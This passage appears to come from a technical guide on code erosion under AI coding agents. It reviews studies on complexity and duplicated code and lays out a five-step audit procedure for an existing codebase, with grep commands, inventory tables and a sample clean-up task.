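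*SlopCodeBench* also gives reason to doubt a simple link between erosion and model capability. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from where each study looked and what it counted:

| Study | Setting | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlanski and colleagues | New Python programs that agents keep extending | Complexity within functions, repetition | Worse in about three quarters of runs |
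| Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby | New Python programs | Long functions, architectural smells | More smells in larger programs |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Established Java projects | Dependencies between packages and classes | No detectable change in number |
| *Speed at the Cost of Quality* | Projects that adopted Cursor | Complexity of the code | Up 41.6% |
| *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* | Projects that adopted coding agents | Complexity of the code | Up 35% or 43%, depending on earlier use of AI |

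The last two rows come from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) and *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), which used the same kind of before-and-after comparison as Larsen and Moghaddam. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest an explanation that would reconcile the results, but they haven't tested it. Agents may write complicated code inside a module while respecting the boundaries between modules. An established project gives them boundaries to follow, whereas an agent starting from nothing has to invent its own.

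The Java study is the most relevant one for a team with an existing system, and its findings on tangled dependencies are fairly reassuring. However, it covers only six months and leaves out some of its largest projects because the analysis program ran out of memory. It also didn't compare any project with its intended design, so it would miss a problem like a service writing customer data to a text file, which creates no smell.

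### Copies that pile up

The evidence on duplicated code depends heavily on how researchers look for it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* and *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* both found no significant change in the share of duplicated lines after projects adopted AI tools. *More Code, Less Reuse* looked for functions that do the same job but are written differently, using 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI. A model turned every function into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each pull request, the researchers then recorded the highest similarity between a new function and an existing one.

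The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. But the scores measure similarity, not confirmed duplicates, and they come from one project, which may not be typical.

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* shows how duplicates build up. Its benchmark has 75 chains of five tasks in real Python libraries. Each task starts in a fresh session but keeps the code from earlier tasks. The researchers counted a function as rewritten if the agent didn't call it but did call at least 80% of the functions the original calls.

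After the first task, 13.8% of the chains contained a rewritten function. After the fifth, 50.8% did, while the share of tests passed barely moved. These are averages over eight combinations of model and agent program. The rise looks like a steep decline in the agents' behaviour, but a constant risk would produce nearly the same figure:

```
1 − (1 − 0.138)^5 ≈ 52%
```

So half of the chains could have ended up with a duplicate without the agents becoming more careless. But the agents did read less of the relevant library code, averaging 84% during the first task and 35% during the fifth, and they reused less of their own earlier code as the chain went on.

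One remedy, a short list of the functions from earlier tasks, worked better than expected. With one model, it raised the share of those functions that the agent reused from 30% to 68%, while providing their full source code left the share at 29%. The format may explain only part of the difference, because the short list also encouraged the agent to reuse the functions and the full source didn't. A drawback was that the agent read less of the library code that wasn't on the list.

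### Step 1: list the stores and what writes to them

An audit should start with data, because a misplaced store gets more expensive to fix every day. For the shop, two searches find most of the code that stores something, and a third command looks at a running server:

```
# database libraries and table definitions
git grep -nE "sqlite3|psycopg|pymongo|redis|shelve|CREATE TABLE" -- ':!tests/'

# Python code that opens a file for writing
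git grep -nE "open\(.*[\"'][wax][bt+]*[\"']" -- '*.py' ':!tests/'

# files that a running container has added or changed
docker diff shop-web-1
```

The third command finds local files however the program wrote them, including the text file that passed all three of the shop's conformance checks. It doesn't cover disks attached from outside the container, so someone has to check those separately. The results go into an inventory:

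| Store | Contents | What writes to it | Backed up? | Approved in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Orders, customers | `repositories/` | Nightly | Decision 4 |
| `saved_searches.txt` | Customers' searches | `services/saved_searches.py` | No | Nothing |

An empty last column means nobody recorded a decision to add the store. A store with several writers also needs attention, even if the team approved it, because each writer may apply different rules to the same data.

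### Step 2: compare the dependencies with the intended ones

A conformance check can list every dependency between layers in the whole codebase, not only those in the latest diff. Each dependency that the rules don't allow is either a breach or a sign that the rules are wrong. A rule that allows a dependency the code no longer has is also worth checking, because it may be left over from an old design.

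The audit has to examine the rules as well as the code, and *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* recommends marking which rules are goals and which are facts. For each rule, the audit could record one of three states:

```
holds       routes may not import repositories
goal        new endpoints use auth/mysql/; 14 old ones still use MongoDB
exception   scripts/import_orders.py may use the driver, until January
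```

The number next to a goal shows whether the migration is progressing. If the number of old endpoints rises from 14 to 16, new code is copying the old design. The date next to an exception reminds whoever runs the next audit to check whether the team still needs it.

### Step 3: look for code that does the same job twice

A clone detector would probably miss the second mailer, so the audit also needs to search for code that serves the same purpose. One way is to list the files that contact each outside service. If two modules contact the email provider, someone should find out why.

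For internal code, an agent in a fresh session can work from a list of functions:

```
git grep -nE "^ *(async )?def " -- '*.py' ':!tests/'
```

```
This is a list of the project's functions. Group the ones that seem to
do the same job, whatever they are called. Then open the code for each
group and say what the functions have in common, where they differ and
what calls them. Do not change anything.
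```

Nobody has measured how many duplicates periodic checks of the whole codebase find. The differences between two copies matter as much as the similarities, because a difference may be the reason the second copy exists, or it may be a fix that someone made to only one copy.

### Step 4: compare with the last audit

The first audit of an old system will probably find more than the team can fix. The trend shows whether the loop is making things worse. These figures for the shop are invented:

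| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 40,000 | 52,000 |
| Stores without a recorded decision | 0 | 1 |
| Forbidden imports | 4 | 5 |
| Forbidden imports per 10,000 lines | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Modules that send email | 1 | 2 |
| Functions with complexity above 10 | 12 | 19 |

The fourth row improves only because the shop has more code. For this reason, Larsen and Moghaddam recommend tracking raw counts alongside any density. They also recommend checking again after at least 12 months, because the gap between code and smells was still widening when their study ended.

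A rise from 12 complex functions to 19 doesn't prove there is a problem, since the code grew by 30% in the same period. The team can check which functions crossed the complexity threshold and whether one of them grew with every feature, as `main()` did in forge. The team should use the same tools and settings each time, or a change in results caused by a new version of a checker may look like drift.

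### Step 5: turn the findings into small tasks

A single task to "remove duplication" invites an agent to change half the project at once. Each finding should become its own task and go through planning, tests and review like any other change. For the second mailer, the task could be:

```
Task:    Send price alerts through `notifications/email.py`.
Keep:    send_email(), including its unsubscribe check.
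Move:    the one caller of send_alert().
Delete:  services/alert_mailer.py, after nothing calls it.
Test:    a customer who has unsubscribed gets no price alert.
Prevent: only `notifications/` may contact the email provider.
```

The "Keep" line is the important decision, and a person who knows the system should make it, because an agent that merges two similar functions may keep the one without the unsubscribe check. The test should exist before the clean-up starts, since the old tests passed with both mailers in place. The last line adds a rule to the conformance checks so that later audits don't keep finding the same fault.

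Before removing the old code for a misplaced store, the team has to copy the saved searches from every server's disk into PostgreSQL, and it has to do this before the next deployment deletes them. If the team decides to keep a duplicate or a misplaced store, it should record the reason so that the same issue doesn't come up again in the next audit.

### A clean-up agent that ran once

Clean-up tasks are easy to postpone, even for someone who has built an agent to do them. *Building SQLite with a small swarm* (Kyars, 2026) describes six agents that wrote a simplified database engine modelled on SQLite between 10 and 12 February 2026. Two ran on Claude, two on Codex and two on Gemini. Each agent repeatedly fetched the latest code, claimed a task, wrote and tested the change, updated the shared notes and pushed the result.

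The agents produced about 19,000 lines of code and 282 passing tests. More than half of their 154 commits only claimed or released tasks. Claiming tasks kept two agents from doing the same one, but agents working on different tasks could still write the same helper function. Kyars calls duplication and drift the largest problem with parallel agents, and had prepared a seventh agent, running on Gemini, to find and merge duplicates.

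The clean-up agent ran only once, at the end of the project, and stopped partway through. By then the agents' progress file alone was 490 lines long. Kyars concludes that the clean-up agent has to run as often as the other agents.

This is one short project, and the clean-up agent never finished, so it can't show that frequent clean-up works. Still, two days of work left more duplication than one session could remove, which is a useful warning about waiting too long. Cleaning up after every change would be too often for most teams, since each clean-up can itself break something.

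Scheduling audits by the number of merged changes makes more sense than scheduling them by the calendar. At 20 merges per working day, a quarterly audit would cover more than 1,000 changes. A team could start with an audit every 100 merges, running the searches automatically and having a person read the results. If two audits in a row find nothing that needs a task, the team can double the interval. If an audit finds a new store containing customer data, the team should halve the interval.
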